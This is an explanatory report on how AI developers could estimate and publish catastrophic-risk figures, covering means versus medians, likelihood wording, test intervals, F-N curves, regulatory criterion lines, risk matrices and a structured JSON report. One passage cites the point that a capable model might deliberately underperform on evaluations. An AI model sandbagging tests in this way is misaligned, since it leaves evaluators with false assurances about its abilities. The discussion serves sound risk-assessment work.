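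There are other good reasons to report the mean. If A doesn't know the rate, the probability it should give to an attack next year is the mean over the possible rates. Expected fatalities also require the mean. If A's 0.1% is a median, its expected deaths a year should be 2.5 or 27 instead of 0.92 or 10. And since uncertainty raises the mean, a company that has to meet a limit in means benefits from learning more.

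Developer B has a similar problem. It may have calculated its 0.8 added deaths a year by multiplying its best guesses for the number of attackers, their chance of success and the deaths per attack. If those guesses were medians, 0.8 isn't an expected value and is probably too low.

The mean depends heavily on the top of the range, where analysts know least. It can also look alarmist, because A would put a 76% probability on the true rate being below its own mean. The mean also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. If every order of magnitude between 0.01% and 1% were equally likely, and nothing outside that range were possible, the mean would be 0.21%. A developer should therefore give the median and the interval as well as the mean, and state the shape it assumed. If a regulator's limit were 0.2% a year, A's median would be within the limit but its mean would exceed it, so the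 regulator would have to specify in advance which figure counts.

### The climate panel's two scales

Some assessments have to express uncertainty in words, either because the audience wants them or because nobody can defend a precise figure. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarizes climate research for governments, has the best-known system for this, with two separate scales.

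The likelihood scale attaches a range of probabilities to each phrase. These are the main ones.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and describes how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement among experts and studies as low, medium or high. Robust evidence with high agreement gives the most confidence. Confidence isn't a probability, so an event can be rated very unlikely with low confidence. In that case, the evidence so far suggests a small chance, but a change in the estimate wouldn't be surprising.

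### How readers interpret the words

In a 2009 study, the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues gave 223 volunteers sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 report and asked what probabilities its likelihood phrases conveyed. The volunteers' answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended, well below 90% for "very likely" and well above 10% for "very unlikely." Their answers also varied with their politics and their existing beliefs about climate change. Letting people consult the panel's table of definitions made little difference, but putting the range in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)," brought their answers closer to the intended meaning.

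Budescu and a larger team repeated the experiment with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, and published the results in 2014. They found the same pattern almost everywhere. Roughly a quarter of the answers fitted the panel's definitions when people had only the table. That share rose to about 40% when the range was in the sentence, so most answers still fell outside the official range.

Bonnie Wintle and colleagues found a larger effect in a 2019 study that tested 924 people on the scale US intelligence agencies use. When the numerical range was in brackets after the phrase, 66% of answers matched the intended meaning, compared with 32% when people had no guide. Putting the definitions behind a link or in a pop-up box helped very little.

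None of these studies tested probabilities as small as 1 in 10,000, the range where AI developers mostly need help. Readers might greatly overstate a tiny risk if they interpret "very unlikely" as closer to 50% than intended, or they might treat the risk as zero. Still, the easiest fix is to write the probability range beside the term every time, which developers could start doing immediately.

### Ranges for risk labels

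To describe catastrophic risks, developers need a scale with finer divisions at the low end than the climate panel's. The panel's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely," covers 0–1%, so it would include both A's entire 90% interval and a risk 1,000 times smaller.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) recommends coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, for both likelihood and severity. It argues that precise probabilities make sense only with the kind of historical data that insurers have, which developers lack for new and rare events. The bands might look like this (the cutoffs are only illustrative):

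| Label | Chance per year of an attack that kills over 100 people |
|---|---|
| Very low | Below 0.01% |
| Low | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Moderate | 0.1% to 1% |
| High | Above 1% |

A's median is exactly on the line between "low" and "moderate," its mean is "moderate," and its interval covers both. A should therefore write "low to moderate (0.01% to 1% a year)." Bands can hide a tenfold difference between two developers, and they give a company just above a line an incentive to argue for a lower estimate. Publishing the figures beside the label mostly solves these problems.

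Numerical ranges would also have clarified Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, which it made partly because its uncertainty had grown. Greater uncertainty alone can justify a higher label if the label follows the mean, but not if it follows the median, which stays the same. For example, if a company's median is 0.05% a year and its interval extends a factor of three either way, the mean is 0.06%, or "low" on the scale above. Widening the interval to a factor of ten raises the mean to 0.13%, or "moderate." With a separate word for confidence, readers could tell whether the danger or the uncertainty had increased.

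### Two successes in ten

Many estimates of AI risk start from a test run only a few times. The cybercrime estimate by Anterola and colleagues uses a simulated network attack in which GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. That gives an estimated success rate of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56%.

The ends of that interval are the true success rates at which the result would start to be surprising. If the model's true rate were 2.5%, it would get two or more successes in ten tries only about once in 40 experiments. If the rate were 56%, it would get two or fewer about as rarely. Any rate in between is reasonably compatible with the result.

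Claude Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 give an interval of about 26% to 88%. If the two models were equally capable, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 17% of the time. The test suggests, but does not establish, that Mythos Preview is better at the task.

In their estimate, ransomware and data theft at large firms add $30 billion times this success rate a year. With GPT-5.5's result, that is $6 billion, and the interval gives a range of $0.8 billion to $17 billion. This range covers only parameter uncertainty. It doesn't cover the chance that a simulated network is easier or harder to attack than a real one, which more runs wouldn't reduce.

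More runs would narrow the interval, though slowly. With 20 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would be about 13% to 29%. Developers can usually run more attempts, since these need only computing time. Trials with people cost much more, as the eight-week laboratory trial with novices showed. A developer that reports a test result should give the number of attempts and successes so readers can calculate the interval.

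### Experts who disagree

When developers lack data, they have to rely on people's judgment. Lewis and colleagues defended the use of judgment in the Reactor Safety Study and compared it with betting on horses, where the final odds match the results very well over the long run. But handicappers see the result of every race, and the group was much more worried about events nobody had experienced, such as the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel. They advised extra caution with any result that depended on such events. Estimates of most AI catastrophes call for the same caution, because nobody has experienced those either.

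People's ranges also tend to be too narrow. In research that began in 1969, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa at Harvard asked students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions. About 40% of the answers fell outside the ranges, when only about 2% should have. Practice and feedback helped, but the ranges remained too narrow. A developer that questions experts should therefore first test them on questions with known answers and publish the results.

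The next choice is how to combine the experts' answers. Suppose a company asks five biologists for the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack. Three answer 0.01% because they believe attackers fail for lack of laboratory skill that a model can't supply. Two answer 1% because they believe a model can supply it. The median is 0.01%. The mean is 0.41%, which none of the five gave. If one of the three changed sides, the median would rise a hundredfold to 1%, while the mean would rise to 0.6%.

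Neither figure is a good summary. The most useful thing the company could publish is the split and the reason for it, because the reason suggests an experiment. A trial of practical laboratory work might move one camp toward the other. Someone who needs a single number for a decision can still use a weighted mean of the two camps, much as the NRC's second big study weighted rival models. But readers should be able to see both camps' estimates and apply their own weights.

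If a company publishes a dissenting estimate of 1%, the press will probably put it in a headline. Staff might then soften their answers, or the company might choose experts who agree with each other. Publishing the estimates without names and letting an outside body choose the experts would reduce both temptations.

### When to give a bound, or no number

Sometimes the evidence gives only an upper or lower limit. If a model fails all 10 attempts at a test, its success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With larger samples, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of attempts, so 300 failures in a row give a limit of about 1%, and 3,000 give about 0.1%. Lewis and colleagues similarly noted that a few hundred reactor-years without a core melt gave, at best, an upper limit on the risk.

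Upper bounds need clear labels. "Below 26%" and "below 1%" might describe two identical models that different companies tested for different lengths of time, but a reader who treats them as estimates would think one model is 26 times as dangerous as the other. Adding the upper bounds for many scenarios will also usually overstate the total risk, since the true risks are unlikely to all be at their upper bounds.

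A bound from a test also depends on how well the test measures what the model can do. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a group that considers superhuman AI extremely dangerous), points out that evaluations give a lower limit on a model's abilities. Later users may get more out of the model with better tools or further training, and a sufficiently capable model might deliberately underperform. A run of 300 failures shows that the model rarely succeeds in that setup. To use that result as a limit on real attackers, a developer has to argue that attackers couldn't get more out of the model than the testers did.

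Collman and colleagues think developers should put a number on the risk even when it is poorly understood, and should include the risk from dangers that nobody has identified. They accept wide ranges, because an honest assessment of a poorly understood danger will have one. They object in particular to leaving a danger out because it isn't well understood, since that doesn't show the risk is low. A developer could justify leaving out AI persuasion, for example, by showing that the risk of catastrophe from it is below some stated percentage.

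Lewis and colleagues, by contrast, wanted analysts who lacked data to state the limits of their knowledge, without pressure to quantify what couldn't be quantified except by giving bounds. They worried about false precision, having just seen policymakers misuse a figure that looked more solid than it was. Anterola and colleagues similarly declined to give a number for biological attacks.

Both positions allow a wide range or an upper bound, but they differ over what to do when even the bound is a guess. Declining to give a number makes sense if it would rest entirely on one assumption that nobody can check, and if no decision depends on it yet. In that case the developer should explain what evidence is missing and who could collect it. But if the developer is going to release the model regardless, it has already acted as if the risk were tolerable, and its staff presumably have a rough idea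 of how large the risk is. Publishing that guess, marked as low confidence, lets critics correct it.

A refusal to give a probability also shouldn't be permanent. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published an upper bound on the damage from a large reactor accident but gave no probability, because it didn't think one could be estimated. Less than 20 years later, Rasmussen's team estimated one. Their estimate was flawed, but people could finally argue about its parts.

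### A sentence for Developer A

A's published figure would change under these rules even though it has learned nothing new. Its 0.2% over two years was a median, and the mean is 0.53%. Its uncertainty also concerns the model as well as the inputs, because A's experts disagree about whether AI can replace laboratory skill. A could put all of this in one long sentence:

"With version 1 of our model available to the public, we estimate a 0.27% chance in each of 2027 and 2028 of at least one biological attack that kills more than 100 people, whether or not the attackers use AI. This estimate is the mean of a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.1% and a 90% interval of 0.01% to 1%. The interval covers uncertain inputs, our experts' disagreement about laboratory skill, and an allowance for attacks we haven't listed. Our confidence is low because the evidence is limited."

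## Plotting frequency against severity

The hypothetical Developer A has reported the chance of an attack that kills over 100 people, but a government also needs to know the chance of attacks that kill over 1,000 or 10,000. An F-N curve covers all of these thresholds on one chart. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people.

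### Building and reading a curve

An analyst lists scenarios, sorts them from most to least deadly, and keeps a running total of their frequencies. Here is the calculation for an invented chemical site.

| Scenario | Frequency per year | Deaths | Frequency of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas cloud over the town | 0.00001 | 1,000 | 0.00001 |
| Tank fire | 0.0001 | 150 | 0.00011 |
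| Pipe rupture | 0.001 | 20 | 0.00111 |
| Valve leak | 0.01 | 2 | 0.01111 |

The last column gives the height of the curve. At N = 100 the curve is at 0.00011, so the site should have an accident that kills 100 or more people about once in 9,000 years. The curve is flat between 21 and 150 deaths because no scenario falls in that range, and it ends at 1,000 deaths, the toll of the worst accident on the list.

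The area under the curve equals expected fatalities, because it is the sum over all thresholds given earlier. For example, the pipe rupture adds a strip with an area of 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 deaths a year, and the strips for all four scenarios add up to 0.065.

The area under the curve corresponds to expected deaths only if both axes have linear scales. Analysts nearly always use logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies by ten, because the figures span many orders of magnitude. On those axes, a sliver at the far right can contain most of the expected deaths.

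Some organizations use an f-N chart, with a small f, which plots the frequency of each scenario against its death toll without adding the frequencies together. *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, an article on dam safety, reports that the US Bureau of Reclamation chose f-N charts, while most bodies that use risk estimates for dams use cumulative F-N charts. The cumulative version is harder to manipulate. If an analyst splits one scenario into ten variants, each point on an f-N chart falls to a tenth of the original frequency, but the F-N curve stays the same.

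### From Farmer's curve to Canvey Island

In 1967 the British nuclear safety specialist F. R. Farmer objected to sorting reactor accidents into "credible" ones, which designers had to deal with, and "incredible" ones, which they could ignore. He proposed plotting the probability of each accident against the amount of radioactive iodine it would release, with a line separating acceptable combinations from unacceptable ones. His chart didn't show deaths or add up frequencies, but the idea of a limit that tightens as accidents get worse comes largely from him.

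The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put deaths on the horizontal axis. Its executive summary compared a curve for 100 reactors with curves for plane crashes, fires, dam failures and earthquakes, and the reactors came out about as dangerous as meteorites. The chart covered only early deaths, although the study also estimated later cancers. A note gave the uncertainty as a factor of five in probability and four in deaths, but readers could easily miss it beside the striking curves. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in 1979.

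Industrial regulators took up the method in the same period. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), studied the oil and chemical installations around Canvey Island on the Thames. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) recounts that Parliament discussed the results and that ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be "just tolerable." The British limit is based on that judgment.

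### Three official lines

Under the British criterion, the risk from a single major industrial activity is intolerable if accidents that kill 50 or more people in a single event have an estimated frequency of more than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE calls its criteria guidelines to interpret with common sense.

That gives only one point on the chart. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, extended the point into the line F = 0.01 ÷ N. The line has a slope of minus one, so accidents ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. HSE put the boundary below which risks are "broadly acceptable" about 100 times lower. Between the two lines, a company must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth, a principle known as ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable." HSE is moving the 2001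 framework onto web pages and says it doesn't intend to change the principles (HSE, 2025).

The Dutch line is much stricter. *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Staatsblad, 2004), a decree on hazardous sites, gives yearly frequencies of 1 in 100,000 for accidents with 10 or more deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more. All three fit the formula F = 0.001 ÷ N².

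The Hong Kong Planning Department's *Hong Kong Planning Standards and Guidelines* presents Hong Kong's guideline as a chart. Its upper line has the same slope as the British one but is ten times lower, and it stops at 1,000 deaths, beyond which no frequency is acceptable. The Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department's *Risk Management of Potentially Hazardous Installations* adds that operators must keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable. The rules cover sites such as gas terminals and the chlorine stores at water treatment works.

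| Deaths | British line, extended | Hong Kong | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |

These lines don't have the same legal force. Dutch authorities had to compare a site with the line when they justified a permit or a building plan, but they could approve a site above it. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a guide for Dutch local authorities, calls the line an orientation value and contrasts it with the firm legal limit on risk to any one person.

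The Dutch no longer use the line in this way. According to the same guide, an evaluation found that the curve didn't match how officials and residents think about risk, and that planners tended to discuss safety measures too late or too little. Planners now use maps of "attention areas," where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Gezondheid en milieu* (2023), a letter to parliament, gives 1 January 2024 as the date of the change.

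### The slope and aversion to large accidents

A line's slope determines how much more a regulator objects to one large accident than to many small ones. Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that when the slope is minus one, frequency multiplied by deaths is the same for a single event anywhere on the line. With a steeper slope, that product must shrink as accidents get bigger.

The hypothetical Developer B's 0.8 added deaths a year could come from an 8% yearly chance of 10 deaths or a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 8,000. Either incident would be 80 times too frequent under the British line. Under the Dutch line, the smaller incident would be 8,000 times too frequent and the larger one 6.4 million times.

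Aversion to single large disasters is a reason to want a steep slope, but the size of the extra penalty is hard to justify. In its guidance, HSE told inspectors to rely on expected deaths, noting that research had questioned building aversion into the mathematics. It gave the intolerable boundary as a "potential loss of life" of 75,000. That figure is consistent with a unit of one millionth of an expected death per year, because the area under the British line out to 1,000 deaths is 0.075 deaths a year.

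### Where criterion lines go wrong

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that these lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Two invented examples using the British line illustrate the problems.

A site fails the test if any point on its curve is above the line, however low the rest of the curve is. A site can therefore fail with fewer expected deaths than a site that passes. If the only serious accident possible at one site would kill 50 people, with a frequency of 1 in 4,000 a year, that site fails with 0.0125 expected deaths a year. A site whose curve stays just under the line all the way to 1,000 deaths passes with about 0.075 expected deaths a year, six times as many.

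The inconsistency appears when a company mixes two options. A plant can store either a chemical that causes an accident with 10 deaths at a frequency of 0.0012 a year or one that causes an accident with 1,000 deaths at a frequency of 0.000012 a year. Both fail, because the limits are 0.001 and 0.00001. If the plant stores each chemical for half the year, the frequencies are about 0.0006 for 10 or more deaths and 0.000006 for 1,000 or more, so it passes, even though expected deaths are 0.012 a year in all three cases.

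Evans and Verlander prefer to minimize expected disutility. This means giving each death toll a score for how bad it is, multiplying the score by the death toll's frequency and adding up the results. The total for a mixture of two options then always lies between the totals for the two options. If the score is the number of deaths, this minimizes expected fatalities. A regulator that objects more to large accidents can use a score that rises faster than the death toll, as in the adjustment with a power of 1.2 described earlier.

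Their argument against using lines as a pass-or-fail test is convincing. It is a much weaker objection to publishing the curve, because a reader with the whole curve can calculate expected disutility using any score. HSE itself said the method had drawbacks but had proved helpful "in the absence of much else."

### Developer A's curve

A's yearly frequency of attacks that kill over 100 people is 0.001. The table extends this frequency to larger attacks under the two assumptions used earlier, the 1/N tail and the heavier one. The marginal figures are a fifth of the absolute ones, assuming the model makes attacks of every size more likely by the same proportion.

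| Deaths | British line | A, absolute, 1/N | A, absolute, heavier tail | A, marginal, 1/N | A, marginal, heavier tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Over 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.00002 | 0.000062 |
| Over 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.000002 | 0.000018 |

On logarithmic axes, the absolute 1/N curve runs parallel to the British line at ten times its frequency. The heavier-tailed curve starts at the same point but reaches 31 times the line's frequency at 1,000 deaths and 90 times at 10,000. The marginal curves are closer to the line but still above it, at twice its frequency under 1/N and up to 18 times under the heavier tail.

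These curves use A's median estimate. Using A's mean instead would move every point up by a factor of 2.7. A's 90% interval at 100 deaths runs from 0.0001 to 0.01. The bottom end is exactly on the British line, which implies a 95% probability that A's absolute risk is above that line. The same calculation gives about 69% for the marginal risk, if the one-fifth share is right.

Developer B has published only an average number of deaths a year, so readers can't draw its curve, but they can still compare the average with the British line. Even if that line continued to 8 billion deaths, the area under it would be only about 0.23 deaths a year. B's model adds 0.8 deaths a year, so its curve must be above the line somewhere, whatever sizes of incident make up the average.

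The marginal curve is the fairer one to compare with a chemical plant's curve. Without the plant, the town would face no chlorine cloud, so the plant's absolute and marginal risks are the same. Most of A's absolute risk, however, would exist without its model.

Unlike an ordinary F-N curve, a marginal curve can rise as N increases. Suppose that without the model, attacks that kill 200 people have a yearly frequency of 0.0008. The model causes no additional attacks, but a quarter of these kill 2,000 people instead. The added frequency is then zero for attacks that kill at least 100 people and 0.0002 for attacks that kill at least 1,000. If a model made small attacks rarer, the marginal figure would be negative, and a logarithmic axis can't show negative numbers.

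A's curves with and without its model would be hard to tell apart on the chart, since a ratio of 1.25 spans only about a tenth of the distance between one power of ten and the next. A developer should therefore plot both curves and give the differences in a table.

### What counts as the plant

HSE defines a single major industrial activity as one whose risk is assessed as a whole, such as all the chemical units one company controls at one location or a pipeline that crosses the country. It warns that the criteria may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. They may not suit AI models either, since these differ from a refinery at least as much as a stadium does.

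The definition matters because a company can get under a line by dividing its activity. If A sold its model as ten regional products and wrote a separate report for each, each product would add 0.00002 to the frequency of attacks that kill over 100 people, a fifth of the British limit. Britain prevents this for factories by counting one company's units at one site together. The closest equivalent for AI would be to assess everything a company makes available anywhere as one activity.

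Dutch regulators had a similar problem with roads and pipelines, so they calculated the risk per kilometer of route. This let them compare a long pipeline with a short one, but total risk could still grow as a country added kilometers, even if no route exceeded the line. A limit per model or per million users would have the same weakness.

A limit per company doesn't cap the total either. Britain has roughly 1,400 major hazard sites. If each one just met the criterion, the country would have an accident with 50 or more deaths about every three and a half years, which ministers in the 1970s presumably didn't intend to accept. The limit works because most sites are far below it. Caputo and colleagues note that discussions of AI risk management tend to focus on individual companies, although society accepts risk from all of them together. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a government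 could set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among them.

### Who bears the risk

People who live near a refinery usually know it is there, and some work in it. They can object to an expansion through the planning system. The victims of an AI-assisted attack, however, might never have used the model and might live in a country where its developer does no business.

Scaling the line up in proportion to the number of potential victims leads to absurd limits, because a model could harm far more people than live near a refinery. Canvey Island had about 33,000 residents in the 1970s, and the world could be divided into about 240,000 communities of that size. Allowing each of them the British limit would permit about 24 attacks a year that kill over 100 people. Leaving the line unscaled is much stricter, because it applies the limit for one town and one site to the whole world. The British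 criterion implies neither approach, so some public body would have to choose.

HSE also uses limits on individual risk, the yearly chance that a particular person dies. For the public, it treats a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below 1 in 1 million as broadly acceptable. If A's absolute risk of 0.92 to 10 expected deaths a year is spread evenly over 8 billion people, each person's risk is between 1 in 9 billion and 1 in 800 million a year. That is far below the broadly acceptable threshold, even though A's risk is intolerable by the societal line.

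The societal measure is more informative here. If a danger reached everyone on Earth equally, the broadly acceptable level of individual risk would allow 8,000 deaths a year. HSE notes that a low average risk to each person can still add up to a total that society won't accept.

Risk from attacks isn't spread evenly either, since people in large cities probably face more of it. A government might want a curve that counts only deaths in its own country, but the national curves wouldn't add up to the global one. An epidemic that kills 60 people in each of two countries would count in the global figure for over 100 deaths but in neither national one.

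### A curve without data

Engineers who draw a curve for a chemical site have failure records for tanks and valves, models of how gas spreads, and maps of where people live. The number of people within reach limits how far the curve extends to the right. Even so, HSE warned its inspectors that the inputs to its quick calculations could be very uncertain and that the results should indicate a level of risk rather than an absolute value.

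A has one estimated point and two guesses about the tail. The rest of its curve is calculated from these, but on a chart it looks as well supported as a refinery's curve. The list of scenarios behind an AI curve is also likely to be incomplete. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems. A missing scenario lowers the curve at every death toll up to the number of people that scenario would kill.

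Other forecasts suggest how far off the tail could be. The Forecasting Research Institute's specialists put the baseline risk of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, more than 100 times the value on A's heavier curve and more than 3,000 times the value on its 1/N curve. Their figure can include laboratory accidents, but accidents would have to explain this very large difference.

A could get a better curve by asking its experts for separate probabilities at 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 deaths, without choosing a formula first. This would also check the experts' consistency, since nobody should give a larger attack a higher probability than a smaller one. On the chart, A should use a solid line where it has evidence and dashed lines elsewhere, show the 90% interval as a band, and mark where it assumes the curve ends.

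The chart also shouldn't appear alone, given the Dutch experience. A resident can more easily understand a map of where a toxic cloud would reach than a point on two logarithmic axes. For AI, the reference scenarios could serve the same purpose as the map, with each one marked on the curve at its death toll.

### Grids of severity and likelihood

Many organizations use a coarser tool, the risk matrix. It is a grid with bands of likelihood on one side, bands of severity on the other, and a rating or color in each cell. A matrix is quick to fill in, and staff can use it for dangers such as loss of control, where a precise death toll would be invented.

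Caputo and colleagues sketch a matrix for AI, with possible tiers from "acceptable" to "unacceptable," and say that every category should correspond to a quantitative measure. In their example, an 85% chance of relatively insignificant harm is acceptable and a 95% chance is not, although the second probability is only about a tenth higher. For serious harm, the cutoff falls between 1% and 5%, a fivefold difference. They also give no time period, so 1% could mean per year or over a model's lifetime.

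Wisakanto and colleagues have built a more detailed tool, a workbook that adapts probabilistic risk assessment to AI. Assessors consider how a model's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and the actions it can take could each cause harm. They trace the steps from the model to the effect on society, choose a likelihood band and a severity band for each path, and record their reasons. The workbook combines the results into a report card.

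The written reasons are probably the most valuable part, because they let a critic challenge a particular step instead of the final grade. The bands limit precision. A path with a likelihood of 0.01% to 0.1% a year and a severity of 100 to 1,000 deaths could have anywhere from 0.01 to 1 expected deaths a year, so the expected deaths for two developers with identical entries might differ by a factor of 100.

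Wisakanto and colleagues also point out that AI systems are harder to break into components than power grids are, and can fail in ways nobody anticipated. Choosing different bands does not solve either problem.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found in a 2008 mathematical analysis that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can also rank hazards in the wrong order. Suppose one attack has a 0.09% yearly chance of happening and would kill 900 people, while another has a 0.11% chance and would kill 110. If the matrix has a frequency boundary at 0.1% and puts both death tolls in the same severity band, it rates the second attack as the greater risk, although that attack causes 0.12 expected deaths a year and the first causes 0.81.

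Splitting a risk into separate scenarios can also lower its rating on a matrix. On the illustrative scale used earlier, A's 0.1% a year falls on the line between "low" and "moderate." If A listed its attacks as 12 separate scenarios with equal probabilities, each would have a chance of about 0.008% a year and be rated "very low." Adding the scenarios together before rating them solves this, and so does an F-N curve, because it is cumulative.

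A developer that prefers a matrix can still let readers approximate the curve by publishing the frequency and severity bands for each cell. Readers can draw an upper curve from the top of each band and a lower curve from the bottom. The gap between the two shows how much precision is lost by using the matrix. This works only if the scenarios don't overlap and the top severity band has an upper limit.

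## Writing the estimate into a structured report

The hypothetical Developer A now has an event definition, a period, a baseline, a range and a curve. If developers scatter these through long documents, a regulator comparing six developers has to search six documents for each item, and may not notice when one is missing. In a structured report, each item has its own field, with the same name and meaning in every company's report.

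### Twelve fields

| Field | What the developer enters |
|---|---|
| Event | The harm, the severity threshold and the rule for counting deaths |
| Scenario identifier | Codes from a shared list, and the share of the risk that those scenarios cover |
| Unit | Exceedance probability, expected fatalities or monetized harm, per year |
| Period | Start and end dates |
| Models and release condition | Exact versions, and one entry from a fixed list, such as "internal use only" or "open weights" |
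| Baseline | A description of the world without the model, and the risk in that world |
| Central value and its type | A number, marked as a mean or a median |
| Interval | Both ends, the probability that the truth lies between them, and the distribution assumed |
| Method | The calculation and its main inputs |
| Evidence | The tests, trials and expert panels behind each input |
| Safeguards assumed | The protections that must keep working for the estimate to hold |
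| Version and expiry | Version number, date of the evidence, expiry date and what changed |

Here is a complete record for Developer A in JSON, a plain-text format in which each piece of data has a name followed by its value.

```json
{
  "record": "developer-a-biological-attack",
  "note": "All values are invented",
  "event": {
    "harm": "Deliberate release of a pathogen or toxin; releases under one plan count once",
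    "deaths_more_than": 100,
    "deaths_counted": "Worldwide, from the disease or poisoning, within one year of first release",
    "ai_use_required": false
  },
  "scenarios": {
    "list": "example-list-2026",
    "codes": "BIO-1 to BIO-4",
    "share_of_probability_covered": 0.75
  },
  "unit": "Probability of at least one event per calendar year",
  "period": { "start": "2027-01-01", "end": "2028-12-31" },
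  "model": {
    "versions": "1, or a later one that is no more capable and has the same safeguards",
    "release_condition": "public access with safety filters"
  },
  "absolute_risk": {
    "mean": 0.00266,
    "median": 0.001,
    "interval_probability": 0.9,
    "interval_low": 0.0001,
    "interval_high": 0.01,
    "distribution": "lognormal"
  },
  "baseline": {
    "world": "Internet access, no comparable AI model",
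    "mean": 0.00213
  },
  "marginal_risk": {
    "against_baseline": 0.00053,
    "against_rival_models_low": 0,
    "against_rival_models_high": 0.00053
  },
  "expected_deaths_per_year": {
    "if_frequency_falls_as_1_over_N": 2.5,
    "if_frequency_falls_as_1_over_root_N": 27,
    "deadliest_attack_assumed": 1000000
  },
  "method": {
    "calculation": "baseline x (1 + share x (uplift - 1))",
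    "share_of_attempts_using_model": 0.5,
    "uplift": 1.5
  },
  "evidence": {
    "uplift": "Laboratory trial with novices, typical-task result, internet-only control group",
    "baseline": "Expert panel; members disagree about laboratory skill",
    "confidence": "low"
  },
  "safeguards": {
    "assumed": "Filters on biological requests; secure storage of model weights",
    "mean_without_safeguards": null,
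    "reason_missing": "No trial yet with safeguards removed"
  },
  "version": {
    "number": "2.0",
    "evidence_up_to": "2026-12-01",
    "expires": "2027-06-01, or earlier if a trigger occurs",
    "change": "Version 1.0 gave a median of 0.2% over two years. No new evidence."
  }
}
```

The probabilities are fractions because someone could read a percentage entered as "0.27" as 27%. They have one more digit than the 0.27% in A's public sentence so that subtracting the baseline from the absolute risk gives the exact marginal risk (0.00266 − 0.00213 = 0.00053). A calculated the baseline mean by assuming that its risk ratio of 1.25 holds across the whole range. With the severity assumptions, readers can also redraw A's F-N curve.

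A hasn't estimated the risk with its safeguards removed, so the entry is "null", the JSON marker for a missing value, with the reason next to it.

Software can check that the median lies inside the interval, that the record hasn't expired, and that the mean fits the stated distribution. If A had entered its median of 0.001 as the mean, the last check would fail. Software can't verify A's assumption that half of all attackers would use its model.

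### What the existing templates leave out

Anthropic's scaling policy comes closest to a developer's own template. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must describe in each Risk Report how it chose the threats, what it knows about each model's abilities and behavior, and how well its safeguards work. It must also analyze the risk that remains from each threat, give an overall assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The policy doesn't prescribe a unit, a time period or a number for any of this.

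Anthropic summarized its April 2026 update on Mythos Preview in a six-row table that runs from the threat model to the overall rating. The description of the threat also has headings for "potential magnitude of impact" and "likelihood of impact", the two quantities a risk estimate needs. Under the second heading, the company gave two illustrative cases. It would consider the harm very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything closely, and more likely if models worked with little oversight. Readers can't get a value for likelihood from this section.

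The EU's template is more detailed. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must send the EU AI Office a Model Report for each model they put on the market. Under the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), they must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they can choose the format. The options include a score, a matrix and a probability distribution, in words or in numbers. Developer A could probably comply with any of these entries:

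- "moderate"
- "probability: unlikely × impact: high"
- "0.01–1% × 100 to 1,000,000 deaths"

Only the last would help a reader compare A with another company. Even the Code's own numerical example, which pairs a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros, has no time period or baseline.

The Code is stronger on almost everything reported alongside the number. Companies must describe each version of the model, their assumptions about how people will use it, and the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing it would no longer hold. They must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. A's record lacks the second figure. They must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Every update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of the changes.

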